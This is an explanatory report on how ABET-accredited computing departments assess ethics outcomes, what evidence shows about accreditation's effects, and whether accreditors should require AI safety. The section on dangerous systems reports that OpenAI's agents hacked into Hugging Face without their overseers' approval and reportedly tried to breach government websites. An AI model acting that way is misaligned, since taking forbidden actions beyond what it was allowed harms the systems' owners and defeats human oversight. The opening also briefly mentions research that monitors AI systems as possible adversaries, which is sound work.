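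Researchers are trying to extend security's methods to this problem. Some treat the AI system itself as a possible adversary in the threat model, then test whether monitoring would catch it if it tried to cause harm. Others look inside models for signs of their goals. A lecturer can teach these approaches as current research. She can show students that an attack on a database no longer works, but she doesn't yet have an agreed test to show them that an AI system is aligned.

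## How departments teach and assess required ethics outcomes

ABET requires computing departments to assess students' ethical judgment, but each department writes its own questions and sets its own target. The results can show where teaching is weak, but they are poor evidence of how graduates will behave at work. Departments also choose how to teach ethics, and few seem to teach it in AI courses. A 2026 review found ethics in fewer than one in ten AI courses.

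### From one sentence to a score

Outcome 4, on professional responsibilities and informed judgment, is too broad to score directly, so departments break it into performance indicators, which are narrower abilities that a teacher can look for in student work.

Complete self-study reports are hard to find because ABET treats them as confidential, but some universities publish the assessment plans behind them. Southeastern Louisiana University's *Bachelors in Computer Science* has a scoring rubric with three rows for outcome 4: how computing affects people and society, intellectual property, and a working knowledge of a code of ethics. In the first row, the university assesses a subject that ABET only requires programs to cover.

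The plan also maps courses to outcomes and assigns outcome 4 to eight of 28 courses. Lecturers score students' work 5, 3 or 1 on each row of the rubric. On the code of ethics row, a student earns 5 for identifying the parts of a code that apply to a situation, 3 for citing improvised standards or recognizing elements of a code, and 1 if she can't identify the ethical issues at all. The target is for 70 percent of students who pass the course to score at least 10 out of 15.

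Scores in the three rows are all odd numbers, so the total is always odd and a student needs 11 points to meet this target. A student who earns 3 in every row, the level that Southeastern Louisiana University calls "accomplished", gets 9 and falls short. Another could earn 5, 5 and 1 and meet the target without being able to identify the ethical issues in a situation. The university also leaves out students who fail the course, which probably raises the result.

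Other departments set different targets. Montana State University (2023) wanted at least 50 percent of assessed students to reach the top two of four levels. Lamar University aims for 80 percent but lets each instructor define the rubric. A department where 68 percent of students reached the required level would meet Montana State's target but miss Lamar's.

### Two years of results at one university

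Tennessee Tech's *Institutional Effectiveness 2023-2024* is unusually informative because it includes exam questions and essay prompts as well as results. Tennessee Tech's *Institutional Effectiveness 2024-2025* has the next year's results for outcome 4 but not the questions. The university divides the outcome into seven abilities and wants at least 70 percent of students to reach the top two of four levels on each. These results come from a course on professionalism, communication and research:

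| Ability | Example of a task, 2023–24 | Result on that task | Result for the ability, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize professional responsibilities | Write an essay on a soft skill you want to improve | 96% | 59% |
| Describe ethical concepts | Match ethical theories to descriptions | 62% | 96% |
| Describe legal concepts | Match 20 laws to descriptions | 78% | 60% |
| Analyze ethical challenges | Explain two ethical concerns about working from home | 94% | 83% |
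| Analyze legal challenges | Choose the conditions that justify whistleblowing | 98% | 87% |
| Apply ethical concepts | Use utilitarianism to answer a manager who wants to release software before testing is finished | 68% | 81% |
| Apply legal concepts | Name the four factors that determine fair use | 70% | 66% |

The essay on soft skills is weak evidence that students have the first ability, because a student could get full marks for a well-researched essay on time management without recognizing any duty to a client or the public. The other task for this ability, an exam question on how software engineers try to ensure quality, was more relevant, and 91 percent of students did well on it.

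By 2024–25 the result for professional responsibilities had fallen to 59 percent. The percentages alone don't show whether the students were weaker or their lecturers had replaced the essay with something harder.

Teaching staff at Tennessee Tech reported that students tend to forget to defend their opinions with an ethical framework unless the question tells them to use one. This matters because at work nobody will tell them which framework to use, or even that they are facing an ethical question. Almost a third of students fell short even on the question about unfinished testing, which named the framework.

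AI appears only once in the published tasks for outcome 4. In a separate course on IT security, students could use generative AI to draft a university privacy policy, as long as they cited it and compared the draft with the university's real policy. This exercise practices responsible AI use, which is similar to the skills in ABET's proposed wording. The question about unfinished testing would need only a small change to cover AI safety. For example, the software could be a chatbot for new parents that nobody has tested for dangerous medical advice.

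Tennessee Tech responded to its 2023–24 assessment results by planning to put more emphasis on ethical frameworks. After the 2024–25 results, it recommended a separate ethics course and more teaching on law throughout the degree.

But both years' reports contain mistakes. In 2023–24, a summary table lists 91 percent for an ethics essay, but the detailed table lists 85 percent. The essay's numbers in the summary are identical to those for the exam question on software quality, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

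The second mistake led Tennessee Tech to recommend more support for group discussions of ethics, which it counted toward the teamwork outcome. In 2024–25, it reported that only 67.5 percent of students had reached the top two levels in this work, below its target of 70 percent. But 67.5 percent is the average for the top level alone. With the second level included, the published figures average about 87 percent, so the department met its target, though the discussions may still need improvement.

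### The self-study and the visit

The department summarizes this evidence in its self-study report, which is due on July 1 of the year of the visit. In its template for 2025–26, ABET suggests that departments describe how and how often they collect data on each outcome, what level they expect students to reach and how many reach it. It also asks for the results of any changes that the department has reassessed, "whether or not effective". At Tennessee Tech, this would mean reporting whether a new ethics course had improved students' grasp of the law.

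The visit is usually between September and December. For outcome 4, an evaluator might read some scored essays, compare them with the rubric and ask how the results changed teaching. She might also ask students where they learned about professional ethics, since a course map can list eight courses under ethics that hardly mention it.

After the visit, ABET gives the university seven days to correct factual errors and later 30 days to respond to a draft statement. The university receives the final decision by August 31 of the following year. An essay from spring 2025 could therefore be part of a self-study in July 2026 and affect a decision in August 2027, more than two years after the student wrote it.

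ABET sets no pass rate, so missing a target is not a shortcoming in itself. A department that reports a 59 percent pass rate and improves its teaching probably gives an evaluator stronger evidence than one that reports 99 percent every year and changes nothing.

### Forty essays and a missed target

Suppose a department has 160 graduating students and scores a random sample of 40 ethics essays. The essays are about an app that tells farmers when to spray pesticide. The app has passed its tests, but an engineer discovers that all the test data came from one region. Her manager wants to release the app nationally on Monday, and students must explain what she should do. The department wants at least 75 percent of the essays (30) to be rated "proficient" or better, but only 27 are, or about 68 percent.

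The lecturers reread the other 13 essays. Nine give sensible advice but no legal or ethical reason for it, and four tell the engineer to obey her manager. The department adds a class on codes of ethics and a practice case to a second-year software course. The next year, 34 of 40 essays (85 percent) are proficient, and the department describes this process in its self-study.

Rereading the weak essays was worthwhile because it showed what students needed to learn. The 68 percent figure is less reliable. With a sample of this size, the true figure for all 160 students could easily be from about 55 to 80 percent, so the full class may have met the target. A more generous marker could also have rated three borderline essays proficient, and then no response would have been needed.

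The later rise to 85 percent is encouraging, but the new class may not have caused it. The second year's case could have been easier, or students could have learned how to score well on the rubric. The department could check by giving students in both years the same case and asking lecturers to score the essays without knowing which year they came from.

Even a perfect score would leave much unknown about the students' judgment. They learned of the problem with the data from the question, whereas a working engineer would have to notice it herself. They also had nothing to lose by telling the manager to wait. And a student could write an excellent essay without knowing how to test the app on data from another region.

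A department could better test whether students recognize their responsibilities by giving them the app's test report, without mentioning ethics, and asking whether the company should release the app. It could then count how many students notice that the data came from one region. The comment from Tennessee Tech's staff suggests that far fewer students would do well on this version. This version would also assess part of AI safety with little extra work, since the lecturers already have to mark an assignment.

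### Ways to teach ethics and their costs

Departments mostly teach ethics through a separate course, modules in technical courses or an assignment in the final project. The costs differ greatly. Suppose a department has 120 students in each year and a full-time lecturer teaches six course sections a year. With invented but plausible times for preparation and marking, the options compare as follows:

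| Form | Usual teacher | Class time for each student | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required course in the department | A computing lecturer | 45 hours | Three sections of 40 students, or half a full-time post |
| Required course in another department | A philosopher or social scientist | 45 hours | The same, but from another department |
| Two-hour modules in six technical courses | Each course's lecturer, perhaps with a guest | 12 hours | About 120 hours of preparation in the first year, then much less |
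| Assignment in the final project | Project supervisors | None | About 60 hours of marking a year |

A separate ethics course allows the longest discussions and makes assessment simple, because one lecturer can collect all the evidence. Oklahoma State University takes some of its assessment data from its Social Issues in Computing course. A departmental committee reviews the data and makes recommendations, and the faculty decides whether to adopt them.

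The drawback of a separate ethics course is that students may not take it seriously. Doore and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that students don't see its relevance if no other lecturer raises the subject. They also report a concern that computing lecturers without a background in the humanities or social sciences may teach ethics superficially. A philosopher would have that background but might know less about how the technology works. For example, she could teach a very good class on who is responsible for a chatbot's medical advice but might need a colleague's help to show students how to test the chatbot.

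Modules in technical courses suit AI safety better, because students can study a failure in the same week that they learn the method behind it. They need no new post, but in the example above they take 12 hours from other material. They also depend on each lecturer's willingness to keep them when the course falls behind schedule.

Doore and colleagues recommend that computing lecturers improve the quality of ethics modules by creating them with someone from the humanities or social sciences, though they warn that such partnerships take time and succeed only between equals. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program brings philosophers into computer science courses to teach ethics modules. Few teaching assistants will have studied the material when a module is new, so Doore and colleagues suggest recruiting some from the humanities or social sciences. A department with little time can start with a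 single assignment from an existing collection.

An ethics assignment in the final project takes the fewest resources and is the easiest to assess, but it comes too late to teach much. During 2020–21, Wright State University tried to check every student's technical knowledge in every core course each term, but it assessed ethics only in Senior Design. Lecturers could therefore still address gaps in students' programming knowledge, but by the time the university found gaps in their ethical judgment, most of them were about to graduate.

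Doore and colleagues think departments should combine these forms. CS2023 calls a single separate course a last resort, but assessment may still push departments toward one because it gives them a clear response to show evaluators. When students at Tennessee Tech did poorly on law and professional responsibilities, staff proposed a one-credit ethics course, partly so that the existing course could concentrate on practical skills.

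### Surveys of ethics teaching

The surveys from 2019 to 2021 are mostly of historical interest because they describe teaching before ChatGPT. In 2019, Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues looked at university classes in AI, machine learning and data science. According to Fiesler, a co-author, 12 percent of the technical classes explicitly mentioned ethics, privacy or a similar topic in their course description or available syllabus.

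*What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020) analyzed 115 syllabi from university courses on technology ethics. It sorted the topics into 15 categories and found that courses differed greatly and followed no common standard. Most courses were in computing or information science departments, but the instructors were about as likely to have a degree in another field, such as philosophy or sociology, as in computer science.

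The most common topics in these courses included law, privacy, philosophy, inequality and the effects of algorithms. Students typically learned to identify ethical issues in a case, consider them from several points of view and argue for a solution in writing. They could do all of this in a class on biased hiring software without testing the software. In their summary of the study, Doore and colleagues do not list AI safety among the common topics.

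*More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) examined 31 separate courses on AI ethics and 20 technical AI courses that included some ethics. Because the study selected courses that already taught ethics, it is a better guide to what such courses contain than to how common they are.

Ioannis Stavrakakis and colleagues (2021) surveyed computing faculty at 61 universities in 23 European countries. Doore and colleagues report that about a third of the departments did not teach computing ethics. The others gave it a small share of the degree, usually in a separate course. Departments that care about ethics were probably more likely to respond, so the true share that taught none may have been higher.

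Richard Blumenthal's 2021 review of 500 US programs avoided that problem because he read catalogs instead of surveying departments. He found that about half the programs required an ethics course. But a catalog doesn't show an ethics module inside an operating systems course, so some programs without a required course may have taught a fair amount of ethics.

More recent studies suggest that ethics is still uncommon in AI courses. *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) says that technical courses give AI ethics little attention and that many instructors feel unprepared to teach it. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026) reviewed 955 public syllabi for AI-related courses at top US universities and found that 83 of them (8.7 percent) included AI ethics.

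The 8.7 percent figure is lower than the 12 percent from 2019, but the two studies chose their courses differently, so it does not prove a decline. It is compatible with Muzny and colleagues' finding that 38 percent of AI majors require a course on AI ethics, because a major could have one ethics course and ten technical courses without any ethics. Many departments may be doing this, although CS2023 and the participants in the 2025 summit on AI education advised them to teach ethics throughout the degree.

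Counts of ethics topics in courses are an unreliable measure of how much AI safety students learn. For example, *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (2026) examines how AI ethics syllabi cover subjects such as inequality and energy use. A student could study these in depth without learning why models fail. No comparable count of AI safety topics in computing courses seems to exist. Researchers could make one by searching the same public syllabi for courses in which students test a model on unfamiliar data, monitor a system in use or deal with a badly chosen objective.

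### The charge of box-ticking

Critics say outcome assessment leads departments to produce paperwork. In their view, a department chooses tasks that most students will pass, sets an easy target, reports success and changes nothing important.

Some of the published plans support this charge. Sam Houston State University used grades from five courses, including Professionalism and Ethics, as evidence for ABET's outcomes. Grades are convenient because lecturers already have to produce them, but a student might get a B for excellent presentations and poor ethical reasoning. At Tennessee Tech, the essay on soft skills produced an impressive figure for professional responsibilities that was based on little evidence. The miscalculated result for group work also suggests that nobody checked the numbers carefully before acting on them.

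ABET can reasonably reply that it defines evaluation as a process that "results in decisions and actions regarding program improvement", so a department that only files its results does not meet the definition. The evaluators' visit also makes it harder for a department to rely on a neat table. Departments that choose their own tasks can use cases that suit their students, whether they train game developers or hospital software engineers. If ABET imposed a national ethics exam, departments might just teach students to pass it.

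This reply shows more convincingly that departments use their results than that the results measure judgment. Tennessee Tech's staff found a weakness in their students' reasoning and proposed changes, which goes beyond completing the required paperwork. But ABET does not require the tasks to be realistic or difficult, and an evaluator has only about three days on campus to review a whole program against every criterion. That may be enough time to confirm that the department scored its ethics essays, but not to judge whether the essay question was worth asking.

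Departments could fix several of these problems without any change to ABET's criteria. They could publish the questions with the results, ask a second lecturer to score some of the work and include at least one task that doesn't tell students where the ethical problem is. The last change might lower scores, so a department worried about its next accreditation visit might avoid it.

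## Whether requirements change what is taught

ABET's ethics requirements have clearly changed the documents departments write and have probably changed teaching, but there is little good evidence that they have changed how graduates behave. Most of the research is about engineering degrees, which fall under a different ABET commission from computer science degrees.

A requirement can change documents without changing teaching, as when a department adds "AI risks" to a syllabus but leaves the lectures as they were. It can also change teaching without affecting graduates, if students have forgotten a good new lecture by the time they start work. The evidence on documents is strong, partly because a department can't pass a review without describing how it meets each criterion. The evidence on teaching is moderate, since surveys and interviews mostly agree but don't compare accredited departments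 with unaccredited ones. The evidence on graduates is weak because it comes mainly from their opinions of themselves and from one short section of an exam.

### Graduates of 1994 and 2004

The largest study examined Engineering Criteria 2000, which required every engineering program to assess outcomes on ethics and societal impact. ABET began using these criteria in 1998 and made them mandatory in 2001 (Peterson, 2024, *A longitudial study of the ABET outcomes based accreditation model*).

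In 2002, ABET commissioned researchers at Pennsylvania State University to find out whether the criteria were working. *Engineering Change* (Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein, 2006) sampled 203 programs at 40 institutions in seven fields, including computer engineering but not computer science. The researchers received answers from 147 program chairs, 1,243 faculty members and 1,622 employers. They also surveyed graduates of these institutions, and received replies from 5,494 of the 1994 graduates (42 percent) and 4,330 of the 2004 graduates (34 percent).

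The graduates rated their abilities at the time of graduation from 1 (no ability) to 5 (high ability). After adjusting for differences in the graduates' backgrounds and universities, the researchers found higher ratings in 2004 on all nine abilities they measured. The table gives the two results closest to ethics and two others for comparison:

| Ability | 1994 graduates | 2004 graduates | Rise in standard deviations |
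|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of societal and global issues | 2.95 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Ethics and professionalism | 3.66 | 4.04 | 0.46 |
| Working in groups | 3.83 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Applying mathematics and science | 4.02 | 4.07 | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.80 standard deviations means the average 2004 graduate rated herself higher than about 79 percent of 1994 graduates had rated themselves. The mathematics and science result also matters because some faculty had feared that teaching more professional skills would weaken technical teaching.

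At least three-quarters of program chairs said their programs had increased their emphasis on communication, teamwork, modern tools, technical writing, lifelong learning and design. Between half and two-thirds of faculty said they used more group work, case studies and similar methods. Fewer chairs reported more emphasis on ethics and societal issues, although awareness of societal issues showed the largest rise in the graduates' ratings. Students may have learned about these issues partly outside the curriculum.

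Chairs and faculty disagreed about how much ABET influenced the changes. Seventy percent of chairs said it had a moderate or strong influence on their curriculum, but only 28 percent of faculty said so about their own courses. Eighty-two percent of faculty credited themselves. Chairs, who deal with ABET directly, may overestimate its influence, and faculty may not know that their department redesigned a course with the next review in mind.

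### Other explanations for the higher ratings

Lattuca and her colleagues concluded that the new criteria had a positive and sometimes substantial effect on what students learned. Their data are consistent with this conclusion but can't prove it.

One difficulty is that the researchers collected all their data in 2003–04, so the 1994 graduates had to remember how able they had been ten years earlier. After a decade at work, an engineer may have found out how little she knew about society when she graduated, whereas a new graduate has had no chance to find out. The researchers point to earlier studies in which groups' ratings of themselves correlated with test scores at about 0.5 to 0.7, but this doesn't rule out a difference between rating past ability from memory and rating current ability.

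Students could also have become more aware of ethical and global issues between 1994 and 2004 even if ABET had kept its old criteria. During that time the web became part of ordinary life, companies moved more of their work abroad, and the collapse of Enron in 2001 drew public attention to professional misconduct. A sample of unaccredited programs would have helped to separate the effect of these events from that of the new criteria, but the study included only ABET-accredited programs.

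The employers' answers are the most serious challenge to the graduates' ratings. Barely half of employers thought new engineers adequately understood the organizational, cultural and environmental contexts of their work, and employers on the whole thought this understanding had declined somewhat over the previous seven to ten years. Graduates reported their largest gain in a similar area. Employers may have paid less attention to this understanding than to other skills, since only about a quarter rated knowledge of global and social contexts as highly important or essential. They did see modest improvements in teamwork and communication, so their answers did not simply reflect a low opinion of young people.

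The evidence on teaching methods is more convincing. In the study, clear instruction, contact with instructors and active learning had the strongest links to graduates' ratings of their abilities. An accreditor can require departments to assess ethics, but it has much less control over whether lecturers explain it well.

*Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes* (Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues, 2007) used the same surveys to study whether the new criteria affected some programs differently from others. Such comparisons can partly make up for the lack of unaccredited programs to compare against, but they still depend on graduates' views of their own abilities.

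### More ethics content and exam results

The Penn State team had planned to use scores from the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, a national test that many engineers take on the way to a professional license, but could not get permission. Barry and Ohland (2012) did get access to exam scores, and *ABET Criterion 3.f* used them to test whether students learned more ethics in programs that required more of it.

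One study covered 23 civil, electrical and mechanical engineering programs at nine public universities in the southeastern United States, using data from 1996 to 2005. The researchers interviewed program representatives and read 49 self-study reports to find out how many required courses covered professional and ethical responsibility and what share of the required credits these courses made up. They compared these amounts with the scores of nearly 10,000 students on the ethics part of an exam. They adjusted each ethics score for the student's performance on the whole exam, so that having stronger students would not make a program's ethics teaching look more effective.

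The amount of ethics content was statistically related to the scores, but not consistently. Programs with more required content did not always do better than programs with less. In the dissertation behind the article, *Methods of incorporating understanding of professional and ethical responsibility*, Barry suggests that the quality of instruction may matter more than the quantity. This is plausible and fits the Penn State results, but Barry did not measure quality directly.

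In *How do Civil, Electrical, and Mechanical Engineering Students Compare?*, Barry and Whitener (2011) found that the university, the student's major, the number of required courses and the timing of the exam together explained only 7.9 percent of the variation in unadjusted ethics scores. On their published figures, the number of courses alone explained about 0.03 percent, which gives a department little reason to expect better scores from requiring more ethics courses. Whether a student took the exam before or after her program changed its curriculum explained much more, but that could also reflect changes in the exam or in the students over nine years.

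The exam is a limited measure of ethics. The average score on its ethics section was only about 3.7 points, so the section was probably short, and a lucky guess could have noticeably changed a student's score. It also tests whether students know the right answer, not whether they would act on it when a manager wants them to keep quiet. *Work in Progress* (2026), a conference paper on engineering ethics, argues that teaching since Engineering Criteria 2000 has done more for students' awareness and judgment than for their intention to act and actions. This claim is not a measured result, but neither the graduate surveys nor the exam could disprove it.

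The study provides better evidence about how departments responded to ABET. Most of the programs added ethics courses or content, and their representatives cited the new criteria far more often than any other reason. Some still met the requirement with very little content. Many departments were unsure how much was enough, even after several reviews. Barry and Ohland attribute much of the pressure to add more to the lack of clear feedback from ABET's visits. A vague requirement can evidently lead one department to do almost nothing and another to add material in case an evaluator asks for it.

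### How lecturers responded to the ethics requirement

*Compliance or Catalyst* (Polmear and Bielefeldt, 2022) helps explain why departments responded so differently. It analyzes interviews from 2016 and 2017 with 20 people who taught ethics to engineering students at 17 US institutions. The interviewers had not planned to ask about accreditation, so the sample includes only people who brought it up themselves.

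Five of them said accreditation had helped get ethics into the curriculum. One taught a course on ethics and society that had grown out of his department's efforts to meet the new criteria. Another, who taught a final-year design course, said ABET was the main reason the course included ethics. She met little resistance from colleagues, because they accepted that they had to cover the subject.

Seven participants described departments or colleagues that wanted only to comply. The example closest to computing comes from a lecturer, called Deb in the paper, who sat on the curriculum committee of an electrical and computer engineering department when the criteria changed. She recalled that the department wanted to "get past this requirement, this ABET requirement, and not do anything". It put ethics into her introductory course and gave her almost no guidance. She felt responsible for the whole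 department's accreditation because her colleagues would have blamed her if the evaluators had complained.

On paper, Deb's department probably looked much the same as one that took ethics seriously, since each had a required course that covered it. But even though Deb's department was reluctant, it taught some ethics that it otherwise would not have.

These interviews can't show how common either response was. The researchers chose people whose teaching looked exemplary. The interviewees who complained about minimal compliance were describing other people's attitudes, and because they care about ethics themselves, they may have underestimated what their colleagues do.

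### A safety requirement in chemical engineering

Chemical engineering is a closer comparison with AI safety because ABET added a technical safety requirement for chemical engineering degrees after an accident. In 2007, a chemical reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida ran out of control and the reactor exploded. The owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had no experience with reactive chemistry before then. According to *CSB Recommendations From the T2 Laboratories Inc. Investigation*, the US Chemical Safety Board found that most US chemical engineering degrees did not specifically teach students to recognize or manage the hazards of reactive chemistry. It recommended that ABET and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers work together to require this teaching.

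ABET changed its criteria in 2011. White (2026) notes in *Establishing Process Safety Culture in the Chemical Engineering Curriculum* that the current wording requires students to learn about the design, analysis and control of processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes". The phrase about hazards is about as short as the computing commission's proposed words on the responsible use of AI, and also comes at the end of a longer requirement.

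Departments taught more process safety over the following years. Ford, Dahm and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education*, combined a new survey with three earlier ones:

| Year of survey | Institutions or departments responding | Share requiring a process safety course |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% |

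In 2023, another 46 percent of respondents taught process safety throughout the curriculum without requiring a separate course. ABET's wording allows either approach, so departments that added a separate course did more than ABET required. In a 2016 survey, one department reported dropping another required course to make room for one.

Departments with a separate course generally expected students to reach a higher level than departments that only spread the subject across other courses. This surprised Ford and her colleagues, because a department can set the same goals either way. The finding gives some reason to doubt CS2023's advice to use a separate ethics course only as a last resort, but the survey recorded what teachers expected, not what students learned.

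ABET's requirement doesn't account for the whole increase. The four surveys reached different departments, and about half of the 2023 respondents taught process safety themselves, which probably made the subject look more common than it was. Chemical engineers had also been preparing since the late 1980s. By the time of the explosion, lecturers had a textbook written for undergraduates, workshops run with industry and dozens of ready-made teaching modules. Computing lecturers would have much less to work with if ABET required AI safety today.

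### Evidence from computing

Departments might not adopt model curricula at all. Much of the evidence on adoption of the 2013 computer science curriculum comes from the counts of required security and ethics courses. These counts suggest limited adoption, but they miss material that departments taught inside other courses.

It is too early to know how CS2023 has affected graduates. The final report appeared in June 2024, so students who entered a degree revised for fall 2025 would normally graduate in 2029. Researchers can already compare syllabi from before and after 2024, but they would need to account for ChatGPT, which gave departments a reason to teach more about AI regardless of what CS2023 recommended.

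CSAB's board dropped ABET's earlier draft for computer science degrees after public feedback, which suggests that some departments were not ready to follow CS2023. According to CSAB, the draft called for exposure to specialized platforms, graphics and interactive techniques, human-computer interaction and sustainable computing, in addition to AI and software engineering. Three of the first four names match knowledge areas in CS2023 almost exactly, so the draft probably drew on it. Departments that already taught all of this material would have had little to worry about except more paperwork.

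ABET rarely refuses to accredit a computing program. *Accreditation Statistics* (2025) covers 129 general reviews by ABET's computing commission in the latest cycle, none of which ended in refusal. In 111 of them (86 percent), the program needed no further review until the next regular one. Sixteen programs had to submit a report, one needed another visit, and one had to show cause why it should stay accredited. The share needing no further review was lower in 2022, at 72 percent.

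Departments may pass because they correct problems before evaluators arrive, or because evaluators accept almost any reasonable evidence. The figures don't show which explanation is right or which criteria programs had trouble meeting, so they can't show whether any program added ethics teaching because of a review.

### Which departments the requirements reach

As of October 1, 2025, 438 bachelor's programs in computer science worldwide held ABET accreditation. ABET's statistics do not give a separate figure for the United States, but at most about 77 percent of the 569 US institutions in the 2026 survey of AI programs by Muzny and colleagues could have an accredited program. That would require every accredited program to be at a different one of these institutions. The true share is probably much lower, because ABET accredits programs in about 40 other countries and some of its US programs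 are at smaller colleges outside the survey.

Requirements for newer subjects reach far fewer students. ABET accredited 42 bachelor's programs in cybersecurity under its computing commission but only six in data science. Only the data science criteria mention algorithmic fairness, so that wording applied to very few degrees.

Some of the departments best known for AI, including those at Stanford University and Carnegie Mellon University, have long offered computer science degrees without ABET accreditation. Both universities have supplied many researchers to leading AI companies. Accreditation would add little to their reputations with employers, and software developers don't usually need a license. It is more useful to less famous departments. In September 2025, for example, Northeastern Illinois University announced that its bachelor's degree in computer science had gained ABET accreditation.

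Selective universities do seek accreditation for engineering, so prestige alone doesn't explain the difference. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cornell and Princeton took part in the Engineering Change study, which sampled only accredited engineering programs. Licensing gives engineering departments a reason to get accredited that most computer science departments lack. But an accredited mechanical engineering degree doesn't show how the same university teaches computer science.

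ABET's influence is weaker still in graduate education, where many AI researchers train. ABET's 2025 statistics list 45 accredited master's programs in engineering but none in computing, and ABET does not accredit doctorates. Someone with a physics degree and a doctorate in machine learning could help train a leading AI system without having studied in any ABET-reviewed computing program. A new ABET requirement on AI safety would more often reach the graduates who build products with such systems at banks, hospitals and software companies.

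## Whether accreditors and model curricula should require AI safety

Four claims support requiring AI safety: computing graduates will build systems that can cause serious harm, they owe the public a duty of safety, electives mainly reach students who are already interested, and a requirement would reach the rest. Each claim is partly true. Together they justify a small requirement on testing AI systems and limiting the damage those systems can do, but they support a broad course on AI risk less strongly. The shortage of teachers and the ease of complying in name only are more serious objections than the speed of change in AI.

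### Published positions

Few people have publicly argued about whether accreditors and model curricula should require AI safety. Most of those who want more required content want courses to cover ethics, and they usually address universities rather than accreditors.

Amruth Kumar, who helped lead the CS2023 project, wants to make ethics "unavoidable" in computer science (Hurley, *Why Prof. Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics 'unavoidable' in computer science*, 2024). Warford, who teaches AI ethics at the University of Southern California, argued in a letter to the Los Angeles Times that universities "must expose students to values other than efficiency and technical performance" (*If we're in the 'AI era,' college students must grapple*, 2026). A student column in The Daily Princetonian (2025) called for lessons on ethical computing in Princeton's introductory computer science courses.

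Beth Mynatt of Northeastern University wants a wider change. Her Times Higher Education article, *Computer science students must be taught to consider social effects*, calls for a "fundamental course correction" in the field. She thinks students need the skills to deal with the ethics of their work, according to Academica's *Higher ed must change computer science education to prepare graduates*. Tech Policy Press' *Society Needs Higher Education to Train Ethical Technologists* makes a similar case and mentions safety issues related to AI, alongside privacy, security and bias.

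The broadest support comes from *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025), the Computing Research Association's report on roundtables with 202 people involved in AI teaching. Many participants wanted ethics in every AI course and an AI course in every computing degree. The researchers used a language model to summarize the transcripts and warn that they can't rule out invented statements, although one researcher also read every transcript.

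Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the most far-reaching proposal on safety. Interviewed by Gosier (2026) for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, she said AI engineering should become a licensed profession, like medicine, with a code of ethics that ranks safety above profit. She did not ask accreditors to require AI safety, but her proposal could eventually give them a reason to, because licensing bodies often accept only accredited degrees.

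None of these people appears to have asked ABET or ACM to require AI safety by name, and no named person or organization seems to have publicly opposed such a requirement. The closest to opposition is *Feeling Cranky About AI and CS Education*, in Communications of the ACM, where a teacher with 30 years' experience recommends a "balanced, modest, cautious incorporation of AI" in computer science degrees. A short unit on safety would fit that recommendation well.

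### Whether graduates will build dangerous systems

Incidents in 2026 show that AI systems can do serious harm without anyone intending it. That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a technology company, without their overseers' approval. Gosier writes that OpenAI's agents also reportedly breached an Australian government health portal and tried to hack into the US Education Department's website.

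Most computing graduates will never work at OpenAI or one of the few other companies that train the most capable models, but they can still give a model dangerous powers. A developer at a regional bank, for example, might connect a commercial model to customers' accounts, and the damage it could do would depend largely on the permissions she gave it.

The claim is therefore convincing for harms such as lost money, leaked records and bad medical advice, but weaker for catastrophes, because far fewer graduates will build systems that could cause one. This difference affects what every student should learn, since most would use a lesson on permissions or unfamiliar data, but fewer would directly use one on whether an advanced model might deceive its developers.

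### A duty without a license

Sociologist Erin Cech explains in the University of Notre Dame's *Cultivating Public Responsibility in Engineering Students* that engineers must live up to their public welfare responsibilities in exchange for their profession's monopoly on whole areas of work.

Most software developers have no such monopoly, since anyone may write software for a living. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* notes that computing, unlike civil engineering, has no widely accepted model for holding a particular professional accountable for a piece of work. A developer's duty to the public depends mainly on professional codes, which many developers have never agreed to follow. Sharma wants to change this, partly so that engineers could refuse an unsafe order without resigning. She also says licensing is "not a quick fix" and can't begin with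 a law.

However, a developer can have a moral duty without having a license. If she knows that her software could hurt people, she has a reason to prevent it whether or not she belongs to a profession. It is harder to say whether her degree must teach her how to prevent it.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) gives a good reason to require AI safety. It argues that an engineer can know human oversight matters without knowing what form it should take, who should provide it or when. It cites a recent survey in which people had particular difficulty turning ethics requirements into design measures. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) holds engineers responsible for the objectives, assumptions and validation behind an AI system's work, as well as for its final output. A graduate who has never tested a model can't meet that responsibility competently, even if she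 sincerely accepts it.

### Whether electives are enough

An elective on AI safety will mostly attract students who already care about it or see a career in it. The Daily Princetonian reported that Princeton had a couple of courses on ethics but gave the subject no formal place in the introductory sequence, which students from many disciplines take.

Growing demand weakens this argument a little. Geller (2026) reports in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* that student interest in AI safety is rising rapidly and that colleges are expanding their teaching. If most computing students signed up for an AI safety elective, a requirement would add little.

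Interested students may not get a place, though. One participant in the roundtables called admission to AI courses "a crapshoot", even for computer science majors. Cowit and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey in which 60 percent of responding departments did not require an AI course for their general computing degree. Only 56 of the 149 invited departments responded, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that many graduates who later build AI products will have had no formal teaching on AI. AI safety teaching would reach them only if it were part of a required course.

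### Whether a requirement reaches the others

A requirement can reach reluctant students. In a comment below Mynatt's article in Times Higher Education, an anonymous lecturer describes teaching an ethics module that students must pass because their university wants BCS accreditation. The lecturer says some students enjoy arguing about questions without a right answer, while others can't wait to return to their code. Most of the second group would probably have skipped an elective, but the lecturer doesn't say what they learned from the required module.

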